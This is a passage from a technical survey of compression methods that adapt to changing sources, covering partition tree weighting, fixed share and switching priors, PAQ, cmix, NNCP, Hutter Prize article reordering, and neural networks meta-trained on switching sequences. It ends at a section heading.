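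The bound is smallest at w = 0.78 × √n, where n is the length of the whole file. It is then about 3.7 × √n bits per segment, which totals about 37,000 bits for ten segments of 100,000 symbols each. If the segments alternate between the coins 0.1 and 0.9, the average formula gives about 9,000 bits at the same memory of 780 symbols, and 4,000 at the best memory of 180. A worst-case guarantee has to be higher than an average, but part of the gap may exist only because the proof assumes that every segment is as bad as possible. Mattern suspects from simulations that the worst case may not be able to occur in several neighbouring segments at once.

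An encoder that doesn't know n in advance can lengthen the memory as it goes, to about 1.1 × √k after k symbols. The bound then rises to 5.2 × √n per segment. The encoder can instead restart with a doubled estimate of n whenever the file exceeds the current estimate, but this multiplies the leading term by 3.4 rather than 1.4.

Predictions can still become extreme, and the bound still adds the same amount for a tiny change in the source as for a large one. *Generalized Probability Smoothing* (Mattern, 2017) addresses both problems for alphabets of any finite size N. At each step, the smoothing rule has a weight of 1 − α to assign. The modified rule assigns a fraction 1 − ε of this weight to the symbol that occurred and divides the rest equally among the other symbols. No probability can then fall below ε/N, which limits the loss when an unlikely symbol occurs. If ε is too large, however,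 the predictor can't assign a high enough probability to a symbol that is nearly certain to come next.

In the new bound, a measure of how far the source moves replaces the number of segments. The measure is

C = 1 + Σ |p_new(x) − p_old(x)|,

where the sum runs over all change points and all symbols x. With suitable settings, the redundancy is of order C × √(n log n). Consider a coin that moves from 0.1 to 0.9 in 100 equal steps during a file of a million symbols. It has 101 segments, so the 2015 bound is about 374,000 bits. But the movement adds up to 1.6, exactly as for a single jump from 0.1 to 0.9, so C is 2.6 and the 2017 bound is about 28,500 bits. The newer theorem therefore says much more about slow drift. For a single abrupt change between distant coins it is the weaker of the two because of the extra logarithm.

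Mattern proves a redundancy bound of order s × √n × log n for count scaling, with about √n symbols between scalings and a factor so small that hardly any of the old counts survive. The KT estimator with resets at growing intervals has a slightly better bound, of order s × √(n log n), but Mattern reports that resets typically compress real data worse than scaling does. These results are compatible because the bound also has to cover a long run of one symbol followed by a long run of another, where old counts only do harm. Old counts are worth keeping when neighbouring segments resemble each other.

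### Averaging over every segmentation

A predictor that averages over all possible histories of change doesn't need a memory length chosen in advance. A file of 2,048 symbols has 2 to the power 2,047 segmentations, far too many to process one by one. The information theorist Frans Willems found a way to group them, known as the transition diagram. If the predictor restarts a KT estimator at each change point, two segmentations with the same latest change point give the same next prediction. At step t, the current segment can have started at only t positions, so t estimators are enough.

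The method gives each estimator a weight and predicts with the weighted average of the estimators' probabilities. After each symbol, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the estimator gave to that symbol, then moves a small fraction of every weight to a new estimator that starts at the next symbol. The transition probabilities in the diagram set this fraction. After a change, an estimator that started near the change point soon predicts better than the older ones, so its share of the total weight grows. The method does not test for changes, so it has no alarm threshold to set.

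Running t estimators at step t takes n(n + 1)/2 updates over n symbols, which is 2.1 million for 2,048 symbols and 500 billion for a million. György and colleagues describe a fuller version whose states also record the number of changes so far. Its regret is within a constant of the optimum, but the number of states at step t grows as t². The simpler version, which leaves out the number of changes, still has regret of the optimal order, and later work set out to speed up this quadratic method.

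Dropping most of the possible starting points saves time. In live-and-die coding, Willems and Krom end estimators on a fixed schedule so that only about log₂ t of them are running at step t. This worsens the regret bound by a logarithmic factor. György and colleagues make the trade-off between running time and regret adjustable for any base predictor. For γ between 0 and 1, the running time is of order n^(1+γ) × log n times that of one base-predictor step, and the regret is of optimal order. At γ = 0, the running time falls to order n log n such steps, and the regret rises by a factor of log n.

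Shamir and Merhav also give two schemes that do a fixed amount of work per symbol. One always has a redundancy per symbol of order √(log n / n). The other reaches the optimal order, log n / n, when the changes are large, but for small changes it guarantees only log log n / log n, which shrinks very slowly as n grows. A few symbols are enough to locate a large change, but a small one is hard to tell from chance variation.

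### Partition tree weighting

Partition tree weighting restricts the segmentations instead of the lifetimes of the estimators. A file can stay whole or split exactly in half, and each half can do the same, down to single symbols. This allows 5 of the 8 possible segmentations for 4 symbols, and 458,330 of about 2 billion for 32 symbols.

Let ρ be the base predictor, such as the KT estimator, and let ρ(x) be the probability it gives to a string x when it starts afresh. For a string of 2 to the power d symbols, Veness and colleagues define

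PTW_d(x) = ½ ρ(x) + ½ PTW_(d−1)(first half of x) × PTW_(d−1)(second half of x),

and PTW_0 is simply ρ. Half of the weight goes to the assumption that the string has no change, and the other half goes to all the ways of coding its two halves separately.

The string 11110000 illustrates the recursion. The KT estimator gives 11 a probability of 3/8, and treating the two symbols separately gives 1/4, so PTW₁(11) is the average, 5/16. For 1111, the KT probability is 0.273 and the square of 5/16 is 0.098, which average to 0.186. By symmetry, 0000 has the same value. For the whole string, the KT probability is 0.0011 and the square of 0.186 is 0.0344. Their average, 0.0177, corresponds to a code length of 5.82 bits, compared with 9.87 bits for the KT estimator alone.

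The same reasoning gives a bound for the file of 2,048 symbols that changes coins at the midpoint. The relevant segmentation splits the file once and leaves both halves whole. These three choices each have weight 1/2, so the segmentation adds 3 bits. Because each coin's bias is unknown, the KT estimator adds at most 6 bits in each half, or 12 in all. The total is at most 15 extra bits, and on average about 12. This is below Merhav's figure of 22 because the midpoint is one of the exceptional positions to which this code gives more weight.

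The recursion takes little computation because a new symbol affects only the intervals that contain it, one at each level of the tree. A completed first half needs no further updates, so a single number can represent it while the second half is in progress. For a million symbols, the method needs 21 running estimators at any time and about 21 million updates in all. In general, for n symbols, the time is of order n log n and the memory of order log n. The method also works when the file's length is unknown in advance. The tree can grow by one level whenever the length passes a power of two, which adds at most 0.58 bits each time.

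### Changes in awkward places

The number of bits the tree needs to encode a boundary depends on where the boundary falls. If the change comes a third of the way through, after symbol 683, the tree can place a boundary exactly there only by cutting the first segment into pieces of 512, 128, 32, 8, 2 and 1 symbols, and the second into pieces of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. These 12 pieces require 11 splits and 10 decisions not to split further (single symbols need no decision), so the segmentation takes 21 bits, compared with 3 for a boundary at the midpoint.

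The larger loss comes from learning, because the KT estimator restarts in every piece even though only two coins produced the data. By the KT bound, the 12 restarts add up to 39.5 bits, compared with 12 bits for a change at the midpoint. The bound on the total loss is therefore 60.5 bits instead of 15. The actual loss may be lower, because the average also includes coarser segmentations that put the boundary a few symbols off but let the estimator learn from longer pieces.

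Veness and colleagues show that the tree can reproduce any division into s segments exactly by using at most s × (log₂ n + 1) pieces, with log₂ n rounded up. Learning each piece takes at most about ½ log₂ n bits, so the redundancy is of order s × (log n)². For two segments in 2,048 symbols, the general formula gives 149 bits, well above the 60.5 bits found by counting the pieces directly. The general bound is therefore more useful for showing how redundancy grows with file length than for estimating the redundancy of a particular file.

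For a fixed alphabet and s segments, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Method, with its running time for n symbols | Order of the redundancy bound |
|---|---|
| KT estimator with resets at growing intervals, n | s × √(n log n) |
| Periodic count scaling, n | s × √n × log n |
| Probability smoothing, n | s × √n |
| Partition tree weighting over KT estimators, n log n | s × (log n)² |
| Willems's transition diagram over KT estimators, n² | s × log n |

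For a million symbols, √n is 1,000, (log₂ n)² is about 400 and log₂ n is about 20. The constants differ between methods, so you can't tell from the table which one will compress a given file best.

### Switching among given predictors

Sometimes the candidate predictors are already available, and only the times to switch between them are unknown. For example, a compressor may have one model for English and another for machine code, or models of two coins with known biases. The literature calls such predictors "experts". A weighted average of k experts, with weights that depend on past performance, needs at most log₂ k bits more than the best single expert. This guarantee helps little on the two-coin file, where the average favours the first coin by a factor of about 9^819 at the midpoint, and the second coin's weight takes nearly the whole second half to catch up.

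Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, prevents any weight from becoming so small. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, present it in the following form. Let w_i be the weight of expert i and p_i(x) the probability it gives to the symbol x. The scheme predicts with

p(x) = Σ w_i p_i(x).

After symbol x has occurred, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule,

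v_i = w_i p_i(x) / p(x),

and then redistributes a fraction α of the total equally,

w_i ← (1 − α) v_i + α/k.

Here α is the assumed probability of a switch at each step, not the smoothing rate as before. The computation per symbol is proportional to k. In the original version, each expert's redistributed share goes only to the other experts, which makes the bound slightly smaller.

With the two coins 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 0.01, the second coin has a weight of about 0.006 after a long run of zeros, nearly all of it from the redistribution. If the source then switches and produces three ones, this weight rises to 0.05, then 0.34, then 0.82. It rises this quickly because the redistribution keeps it above 0.005 and each observed one multiplies the odds in favour of the second coin by nine.

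The bound compares fixed share with any sequence of experts that consists of m blocks, chosen in hindsight. Over n symbols, the regret is at most

m log₂ k + (m − 1) log₂(1/α) + (n − m) log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits.

Naming the expert in each block takes m log₂ k bits. Each of the m − 1 switches adds log₂(1/α) bits, and each step without a switch adds log₂(1/(1 − α)). The bound is smallest when α = (m − 1)/(n − 1), the actual frequency of switches. For the two-coin file, with k = 2, m = 2 and α = 1/2,047, the regret is at most 14.4 bits. This is lower than the 22 bits from Merhav's formula because the coins' biases are given instead of learned from the data.

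If the source moves to a regime that suits none of the experts, the regret can stay small even though the code length is poor. For example, if the list contains only the coins 0.1 and 0.9, the better expert uses about 1.74 bits per toss on a long run of fair tosses. Partition tree weighting over KT estimators can learn the new coin, but it has to relearn a returning coin from the beginning each time, while fixed share only has to switch back.

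### Switching schemes as priors

Koolen and de Rooij describe all such schemes as prior distributions over sequences of experts. The prior assigns a probability to each sequence, such as "expert 1 for the first 1,024 symbols, then expert 2". The prediction is an average over all sequences, each weighted by its prior probability and past performance. The method does not assume that the source switches at random, and the regret bounds hold for any data.

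The bound for fixed share takes one line to prove in this form. The average over all sequences of experts is at least as large as any single term in it, so the regret compared with one sequence is at most −log₂ of its prior probability. Under fixed share, a sequence with m blocks has a prior probability of at least

(1/k)^m × α^(m−1) × (1 − α)^(n−m),

and taking −log₂ gives the bound above. The 3 bits for the midpoint change in partition tree weighting follow in the same way, from a prior of 1/8 on that segmentation.

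Koolen and de Rooij draw each prior as a hidden Markov model, a diagram of states with arrows for the permitted moves and a probability on each arrow. For fixed share, a state records which expert is in use. The process stays with that expert with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it passes through a shared state, from which a new choice of expert is made. At α = 0 the scheme becomes the plain average used to find one best expert. At α = 1 it uses the same mixture of experts at every step, regardless of their past performance. The standard algorithm for such models computes all predictions in time proportional to the number of arrows in the diagram.

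The diagrams make it easy to change the assumption about when switches occur. For example, the switching probability can fall over time, to roughly 1/t at step t. Each switch then adds at most about log₂ n bits to the code length, and no switching rate has to be chosen in advance. The expected number of switches under this prior is still infinite, so the regret keeps growing slowly even if none occur. If the probabilities fall faster, so that their sum over all future steps is finite, the bound depends on the time of the last switch instead of the length of the file. This suits a choice between a simple and a complex statistical model, where the simple one predicts better on small samples and the complex one may predict better from some point on.

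Another option is to learn the switching rate. The switching method of Volf and Willems does this by applying the KT rule to the sequence of "switch" and "no switch" outcomes. It needs at most 1 + ½ log₂ n bits more than fixed share with the best rate for the data, or about 11 bits for a million symbols. But its states must also record the number of past switches, so the running time grows as k × n². If n is known in advance, Monteleoni and Jaakkola's method reduces this to k × n^1.5 by averaging over about √n well-chosen rates.

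A prior can also encode which changes in the source are likely. For experts in a natural order, such as coins with biases 0.01, 0.02 and so on, Koolen and de Rooij make a switch to a near neighbour more likely than a switch to a distant one. This suits drift, in which a parameter moves a little at a time. Fixed share would use the full log₂ k bits to name the next coin, even when it is adjacent to the current one.

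### When the assumed rate of change is wrong

Every method in this family assumes something about how often the source changes, even if it has no explicit setting for it. In probability smoothing, the memory length sets this assumption. A memory of 180 symbols suits segments of 100,000 symbols from the coins 0.1 and 0.9. If the source never changes, this memory wastes about 2,000 bits per million symbols, compared with at most 11 for the plain KT estimator. If the source changes every 1,000 symbols, it wastes about 200,000 bits per million symbols. The best memory for segments of that length would waste less than a quarter as much.

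Fixed share assumes a switching rate, α. Koolen and de Rooij show that a wrong value of α adds at most (n − 1) × D bits, where n is the length of the sequence and D is the divergence between the best switching rate and the one in use. The figures below are the regret bounds for 100 switches between two given experts in a file of a million symbols.

| Assumption about switching | Regret bound in bits |
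|---|---|
| Fixed share, correct rate of 1 in 10,000 | 1,574 |
| Fixed share, rate of 1 in 100 | 15,263 |
| Fixed share, rate of 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,096 |
| Rate falling roughly as 1/t | 2,116 |
| Rate learned by the switching method | 1,585 |
| Partition tree weighting over a mixture of the two | 6,363 |

Setting the rate 100 times too high adds far more to the code length here than setting it 100 times too low. A rate that is too high adds a little at each of the almost one million steps without a switch, whereas one that is too low adds bits only at the 100 switches, log₂ 100 = 6.6 at each. For the coins 0.1 and 0.9, this amounts to a delay of about two extra ones before the predictor shifts to the new coin. For the coins 0.45 and 0.55, the delay is about 230 symbols, but using the wrong coin adds only 0.03 bits per symbol, so the total added is much the same.

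Partition tree weighting has no rate of change to set, but its weights of 1/2 imply one. Under its prior, a tree of depth d contains 1 + d/2 segments on average, which is 6.5 for 2,048 symbols and 11 for about a million. A file with no changes takes only 1 bit more to encode than with the KT estimator alone, a much smaller increase than smoothing causes. For n symbols with a cut after every one, encoding the segmentation alone takes n − 1 bits. Veness and colleagues therefore expect good results when there are few segments relative to the length of the data. They add that their prior probably discourages clusters of change points more than fixed share does.

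A single switching rate, even a learned one, fits poorly when the frequency of switches itself varies. If a log file is quiet for weeks and then changes every few minutes during a fault, the average rate fits neither period. Koolen and de Rooij's run-length model handles this case by assigning probabilities to the intervals between switches, so it can make both very short and very long intervals likely. Fixed share is the special case in which the chance of a switch doesn't depend on the time since the last one. If the chance does depend on that time, the model generally has to track every possible date of the last switch, and the running time becomes quadratic again. The pruning from live-and-die coding reduces the number of states at step t to about log₂ t, but raises the regret bound by a logarithmic factor.

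## Adaptive coders on simulated streams and benchmark files

Redundancy bounds describe the worst case, and their constants differ between methods, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which method compresses best. They can measure redundancy in bits on simulated streams, where the true source is known, but can only compare coders with each other on real files.

### Five estimators on artificial streams

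In their 2013 paper on partition tree weighting (PTW), Veness and colleagues compared five coders on simulated binary streams: the plain KT estimator, a KT estimator with discounted counts, live-and-die coding, the adjustable method of György and colleagues with its complexity set to 5, and PTW over KT estimators. The streams had either 8,192 symbols with up to 20 change points or 65,536 symbols with up to 40. The change points fell at uniformly random positions, and each segment came from a coin with a uniformly random bias. For each number of changes, they averaged the redundancy over 50 runs.

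PTW had clearly the lowest redundancy when the source changed only a few times. When it changed many times, PTW and György's method both did better than the other three, and György's method eventually did slightly better than PTW but took five times as long to run. This fits PTW's prior, under which the average number of segments is 7.5 in 8,192 symbols and 9 in 65,536, while the hardest streams had 21 and 41.

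A coin with a uniformly random bias has an average entropy of 0.72 bits per toss, but a single KT estimator that ignores the changes in these streams predicts something close to 1/2 after many such coins and uses nearly 1 bit per symbol. With 20 changes in 8,192 symbols, it uses on average about 2,100 bits more than the entropy. The theoretical minimum excess for segments of that length is roughly 260 bits, and somewhat less when many of the changes are small, as they are here.

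The streams closely match the assumptions behind PTW. All changes are abrupt, earlier coins recur only by chance, and the symbols within a segment are independent. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how the five methods rank on a source that drifts.

### The Calgary files

Veness and colleagues then tried the same five estimators on the Calgary Corpus, a long-established set of test files. They used each estimator inside context tree switching, a method related to context tree weighting. It kept separate statistics for contexts of up to 48 preceding bits, or six bytes. The table gives the results in bits per byte for six of the 18 files.

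| File | KT | Discounted KT | PTW | György's method | Live-and-die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| geo (seismic data) | 4.38 | 4.30 | 4.20 | 4.27 | 4.37 |
| obj2 (compiled program) | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 3.07 |
| pic (scanned page) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| book1 (novel) | 2.17 | 2.18 | 2.17 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| paper5 (short article) | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.88 | 3.56 | 4.04 |
| trans (terminal session) | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 2.16 | 2.66 |

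Allowing for change helped most on binary files. Compared with plain KT, PTW saved 6% on obj2, 4% on geo and nothing on the novel. It saved 1.4% on average over all 18 files. Simple discounting achieved more than half of that saving with far less computation, and it beat PTW by 0.01 bits per byte on two files.

No one knows the true source of a novel or a compiled program, so the redundancy of these codes is unknown. The difference in redundancy between two coders is still exactly the difference in their code lengths, because each code length is the unknown ideal length plus that coder's redundancy. PTW's redundancy on obj2 is therefore 0.14 bits per byte lower than KT's, but PTW's own redundancy could be 0.01 bits per byte or 0.5.

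The reason for the gain is uncertain too. In the file with two coins, a context model recovered part of the loss by modelling the change as a pattern. Conversely, a pattern that the contexts don't capture can affect the estimators as a changing source would. The geo file consists of 32-bit numbers, so a six-byte context covers only one and a half of them. Some of PTW's gain on that file may come from such structure rather than from a change in the seismic signal.

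### Hedging in every context

Live-and-die coding and György's method did much worse than plain KT on text, although both allow for changes in the source and have good redundancy bounds. On book1, live-and-die coding used 0.43 bits per byte more than KT, which adds 41,000 bytes to the compressed file.

This is probably because a context model contains many estimators, most of which receive very little data. An estimator that allows for change uses extra bits when no change occurs, because it has reserved some probability for one. These extra bits are negligible in a single long stream, but in a context tree every context in use adds its own.

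If a context occurs ten times and is always followed by the same bit, the KT estimator uses 2.5 bits to encode those ten symbols. A method that must also encode "no change" after each of the first nine, again with the KT rule, can add as much as 2.4 bits, nearly doubling the total. PTW adds at most 1 bit in this case, however often the context occurs.

The pattern across files supports this explanation. The loss was larger on paper5, which is only about 12,000 bytes long, than on the much longer novel. It was also large on trans, a repetitive file in which long contexts predict the next bit almost perfectly, leaving little room to improve on plain KT. György's method did improve on KT on geo, where the data are noisy and prediction relies mostly on short contexts. Veness and colleagues note that a higher complexity setting might have helped the method further, but it was already considerably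 slower than the others.

Discounting avoids this overhead, but inside a context model, the counts in a context shrink only when that context occurs. In a common context, symbols from a page ago may have almost no weight, while the counts in a rare one still depend on its last few occurrences, perhaps from the beginning of the file.

### Bit histories and mixed predictions

The strongest general-purpose compressors combine many models instead of choosing one rate of forgetting. PAQ, a series of programs that Matt Mahoney began in 2000 and many others extended, runs its models in parallel and learns how much weight to give each one. Programmers call this context mixing.

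PAQ adapts partly through its bit histories. For each context, it stores a compact state that summarises the bits seen there, including some information about which came last. When a bit contradicts a long run, PAQ typically discards much of the old evidence. A second table maps each state to a probability, and the program updates this table as it runs, so the weight it gives a recent surprise depends on the file. After three zeros and a one, for example, it comes to predict another one if that is what usually follows, or a zero if the lone one is usually noise.

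The other part is the mixer, a small neural network. It combines the models' probabilities pᵢ by

ln[p/(1 − p)] = Σ wᵢ ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)],

and after the next bit x it adjusts each weight by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (x − p) ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)],

where η is a small learning rate. This is a gradient step that reduces the log loss. Suppose two models give a one the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and both weights are 0.5. The mixture is then 0.6. If a one occurs and η is 0.02, the first weight rises to 0.518 and the second falls to 0.489. When a file passes from English text to a table of numbers, a few hundred such steps can shift most of the weight to different models. PAQ also keeps several sets of weights and uses the current context to select among them, so it need not relearn the weights for a table each time one appears.

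These programs lack the redundancy guarantees of PTW and fixed share. Knoll and de Freitas (2011), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ*, describe PAQ8 in statistical terms and improve some of its modules, but they found no intuitive statistical explanation for others. The development history also doesn't isolate the benefit of adaptive weights. Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, records that PAQ1 averaged its models with fixed weights and compressed a 100-million-byte Wikipedia file to 22.2 million bytes. PAQ6 introduced adaptive weights and reached 19.6 million bytes, but it also had more models and used 808 MB of memory instead of 50 MB.

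cmix, which Byron Knoll first released in 2014, takes the approach further. It combines PAQ's models with others, including a recurrent neural network that learns during compression. The current version needs about 31 GB of memory and a week to compress a billion bytes.

### A network that learns the file as it compresses

Fabrice Bellard's NNCP relies mainly on one neural network. It first replaces common words and word fragments with symbols from a dictionary. The network then learns online from the symbols just encoded. NNCP has no separate mechanism for detecting change. Each gradient step adjusts the parameters to fit the latest text, which may undo some of what the network learned from earlier text.

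Mahoney's benchmark, last updated in March 2026, ranks programs on enwik9, the same billion-byte Wikipedia file that Delétang and colleagues used. Its first 100 million bytes form a smaller test file, enwik8. Mahoney's *About the Test Data* gives the source as a dump of the English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006. Enwik9 contains many changes of topic and format, but because it is a snapshot from a single day, it does not record how Wikipedia changed over time. The compression rates below exclude the size of the decompressor.

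| Program | enwik8 | enwik9 |
|---|---|---|
| NNCP 3.2 | 14.9% | 10.7% |
| cmix 21 | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| paq8px 206 | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| CTW 0.1 (context tree weighting) | 23.7% | 21.2% |
| gzip 1.3.5 | 36.4% | 32.3% |

The context tree weighting (CTW) program ran with 144 MB of memory, while paq8px ran with 28 GB and also has special models for text. The gap between them therefore does not measure the benefit of adaptation.

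NNCP ranks first on the long file and cmix ranks first on the short one, as expected if a network that starts untrained needs more data before it predicts well. NNCP's network has about 199 million parameters. Stored at 2 bytes each, they would take up nearly four times as much space as the compressed file, but the decoder rebuilds them using a program of 0.6 million bytes. Compression takes almost three days on a graphics processor.

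*ts_zip*, which uses a pretrained language model with 169 million parameters, compresses enwik8 to 1.11 bits per byte and enwik9 to 1.08. NNCP's figure falls by 28% between the two files, from 1.19 to 0.85. Some of that improvement comes from easier text in the rest of enwik9, since the figure for gzip, which can refer back only 32,768 bytes, also falls, by 11%. Most of the difference between the 28% and 11% reductions probably reflects what NNCP's network learned as it processed the file. *ts_zip* compresses the shorter file better than NNCP does, but its figures exclude the model's parameters.

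### Changing the order of the articles

The Hutter Prize pays for improvements in compressing enwik9 within limits on memory and time. Entrants found that they could make the compressed file smaller by reordering its roughly 243,000 articles before compression and restoring the original order after decompression. Because reordering doesn't change the content of any article, it comes close to an experiment on how much changes in topic increase the compressed size.

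Artemiy Margaritov used the idea in starlit, a winning entry from 2021, and explained it in the discussion thread *Hutter Prize Entry "STARLIT" Open For Comments* (Bowery, 2021). A program converted each article into a point with 300 coordinates, so that articles with similar wording were near each other. Margaritov then looked for the shortest route through the points, a version of the travelling salesman problem, and put the articles in that order. A reduced version of cmix compressed the reordered text.

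starlit's total was 1.1% below the previous best, but the two entries used different compressors. Successive versions of cmix give a better estimate of the effect of the new order. According to Mahoney, version 19 adopted starlit's reordering, along with changes from another prize entry, cmix-hp. Its output for enwik9 was 111.5 million bytes, compared with 115.7 million for version 18, a saving of 3.7%. On enwik8, the saving was 345 bytes out of 14.8 million. starlit itself reorders only the larger file, and if cmix does the same, most of the 3.7% probably comes from the new order. The changes from cmix-hp may account for some of it, since that entry's main improvement was a larger model, which helps more on a long file.

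The saving is about 17 bytes per article. Specifying an arbitrary order for 243,000 articles would take about 2 bytes per article, or about 500,000 bytes in all. The list in starlit is shorter, about 200,000 bytes after compression. Only the compressor needs the list, because the decompressor can restore the original order by sorting. The prize rules count the size of the compressor towards the total, so an entrant can't hide information in the new order without adding to that total.

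A coder with unlimited memory that kept plain KT counts in each context would gain almost nothing from the new order, since a KT estimator's code length does not depend on order. cmix gains because its bit histories, mixing weights and neural network all depend more on recent data, and because its tables fill up. Margaritov emphasised the limited memory, noting that the longer information stays in a limited buffer, the more likely the program is to corrupt or evict it. starlit had to stay within 10 GB, but cmix 19 gained from reordering with 25 GB. Running the same coder with different amounts of memory could separate the two effects, but none of the published totals come from such a test.

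Another participant in Bowery's thread asked whether the program could save the state of its models, process a few articles and then restore the saved state. This would let the program remember regimes that return. Margaritov replied that the rules left enough disk space for up to ten copies of the state, but that writing and reading them would use time the models needed for prediction. The file would also have to include instructions for saving and restoring, much as the theoretical minimum for returning regimes includes bits to identify the regime.

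The current record also uses a new article order. Orav and Knoll (2024), in *fx2-cmix*, computed 1,024 numbers for each article with a commercial embedding model, reduced them to a single number, and sorted the articles by it. They then grouped neighbouring articles into clusters and restored the original order within each cluster. They moved some page types, such as image pages, to the end by hand. The record table in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists their total as 110.8 million bytes, 1.6% below the previous record. The entry also introduced new language processing and a different set of models, so it is unclear how much the new order contributed.

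The neural compressor jax-compress, which Knoll released in March 2026, gained less. It adapts the earlier tensorflow-compress and adds the article order from fx2-cmix, but its output for enwik9 is only 0.1% smaller than that of tensorflow-compress. However, it ran in less than half the time on different hardware, so a faster but weaker network could have offset a gain from the new order.

### Fitting a coder to one file

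The rankings are harder to interpret because entrants have competed on the same public file for years. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, argues that recent entries are probably overfitted to enwik9, and that nobody knows whether the winners exploit syntax, meaning or just formatting. In one of the clear cases of tailoring, Margaritov chose the random seed for the neural network's initial weights to suit a particular processor, and estimated that this accounted for about 30,000 bytes of the difference when Knoll ran starlit on another machine.

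Fraser exempts PAQ8 from this criticism. Its descendant paq8px has no models specific to enwik9 and does not reorder the articles. The optional adaptive learning rate in paq8px worsens its results on the Wikipedia files, so responding to change faster or more flexibly doesn't always help. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) asked for general-purpose compressors that use at most 8 GB of memory, less than a third of what paq8px used for its result on enwik9.

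## Neural networks trained on artificial switching sequences

Most of the coders described so far use a hand-designed rule to adapt to change. Probability smoothing has a memory length, fixed share has a switching rate, and PTW has a tree of possible segmentations. A neural network can learn such a rule from examples. Researchers generate many sequences from switching sources, train a network to predict them, and then freeze its parameters. Because they know how the data is generated, they can often compute the best possible predictions and measure how much worse the network's predictions are.

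### How log loss leads to a Bayesian average

Suppose a program makes each training sequence by picking one of two coins at random and using it for every toss. One coin shows ones 10% of the time and the other 90%. The network receives only the results of the tosses. Of the sequences that begin with a one, 90% come from the second coin, so the next toss is another one in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A forecast of 82% therefore has the lowest average log loss, and training moves the network's output towards it. After two ones the best forecast is 89%, and after a one and a zero it is 50%. Someone who knew how the program works could calculate the same forecasts with Bayes' rule.

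Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, set out the general argument. If the program picks source τ with probability ψ(τ), a training sequence x has the overall probability

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x),

which is a weighted average over the sources. A network that gives x the probability ρ(x) needs D(ξ‖ρ) more bits on average than ξ does. This divergence is zero only when ρ equals ξ, so minimising log loss pushes the network towards the Bayesian average. The name "meta-learning" refers to the two levels of learning involved: slow training changes the parameters, and the result is a predictor that learns from each new sequence as it reads it.

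This is why a network with fixed parameters can adapt through its context. The weights in a Bayesian average change with every symbol, but they are updated by a fixed function of the past, which such a network can compute. If each training sequence comes from a single coin whose bias is drawn from the prior assumed by the KT estimator, the ideal network reproduces the KT rule. If the sequences contain change points, the ideal network must also weigh the possible positions of the latest change.

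The training data also determine how much evidence the ideal network needs before it responds to a change. Suppose the program uses the coins 0.1 and 0.9 again but swaps them at random during a sequence. If it swaps with probability 1/100 before each toss, three ones in a row after a long run of zeros raise the ideal forecast of another one to 81%. If it swaps with probability 1/10,000, three ones raise the forecast to only 17%, and five raise it to 80%.

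The Bayesian average is the target, but the argument does not guarantee that a network will reach it. Some setting of the parameters has to represent that average well, and training has to find that setting.

### Why the predictor needs memory

Genewein and colleagues prove that a memoryless model of any size can't match the Bayesian average over the possible sources. They call a model memoryless if its prediction at each position ignores all earlier symbols, although its predictions may differ between positions. Suppose the possible sources include two coins with different biases. The Bayesian average converges to the true probability of whichever coin produced the data. A memoryless model makes the same predictions for both coins, so it can't converge to both probabilities.

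Genewein and colleagues note that their argument extends to models limited to a fixed window of preceding symbols, though longer windows should give much better approximations. Similarly, on the two-coin file, keeping separate counts for each preceding bit or pair of bits recovered only part of the loss.

### Five networks and their exact yardsticks

The experiments used binary sequences of 256 symbols. Each segment came from a new coin, with its bias drawn from the KT estimator's prior, and the change points followed one of four distributions. The simplest made all segments the same length, and another drew segment lengths uniformly between 1 and 256. The other two matched the assumptions of PTW and of Willems's transition diagram, so each algorithm gave the best possible average code length on data from its matching distribution.

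A PTW sequence of 256 symbols has four change points on average, but half of the sequences have none and a few have very many. In the version of Willems's method used in the study, the chance that a segment ends is 1/2 after its first symbol, 1/4 after its second and 1/6 after its third, so the longer a segment has lasted, the more likely it is to continue.

Genewein and colleagues trained five kinds of network. Recurrent networks carry a list of numbers from one symbol to the next, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) add gates that control what to keep and what to overwrite. The researchers tested both kinds with and without a stack, an extra memory where the network adds and removes values at the top. The fifth kind was a transformer, the design behind most large language models, which uses an operation called attention to draw on all earlier symbols. The researchers trained each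 kind from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 new sequences. They measured redundancy relative to a predictor that knows every change point and every bias.

| Change points in training and test | Exact predictor for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed spacing | KT estimator restarted at each change | Networks quite reliably reached its level |
| PTW's assumptions | PTW | Best runs near-optimal, plain recurrent network slightly worse |
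| Willems's assumptions | Willems's method | Every run of every network almost equal to it |
| Random segment lengths | None known | Networks beat Willems's method |

The last row shows a practical advantage of this approach. Nobody has to derive an algorithm for a new pattern of change if a program can generate examples of it. With fixed spacing, the changes came at the same positions in every sequence, so the networks did not need to detect them.

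Foucault and colleagues (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction in stochastic, changing, and structured environments*, had already found that very small networks suffice for a similar task. In their sequences, a change could come at any step with a fixed probability, and the new coin's bias was drawn uniformly at random. Frozen networks with 11 gated units scored 99% on a scale where chance is 0% and the optimal predictor is 100%. Probability smoothing, which their field calls the delta rule, was ten times further from the optimum than these networks, and discounted counting was five times further, even though both methods had settings fitted to the same data.

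The gap is explained by how far each forecast moves in response to an error. Smoothing always moves the forecast by the same fraction of the error. In the gated networks, that fraction rose sharply just after a change point and then fell, with almost the same timing and size as in the optimal predictor. The networks' internal activity also contained an estimate of how certain the current forecast was. A linear readout of that activity had a correlation of 0.82 with the optimal predictor's certainty, though the networks had not been trained to report certainty.

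### Changes that follow another pattern

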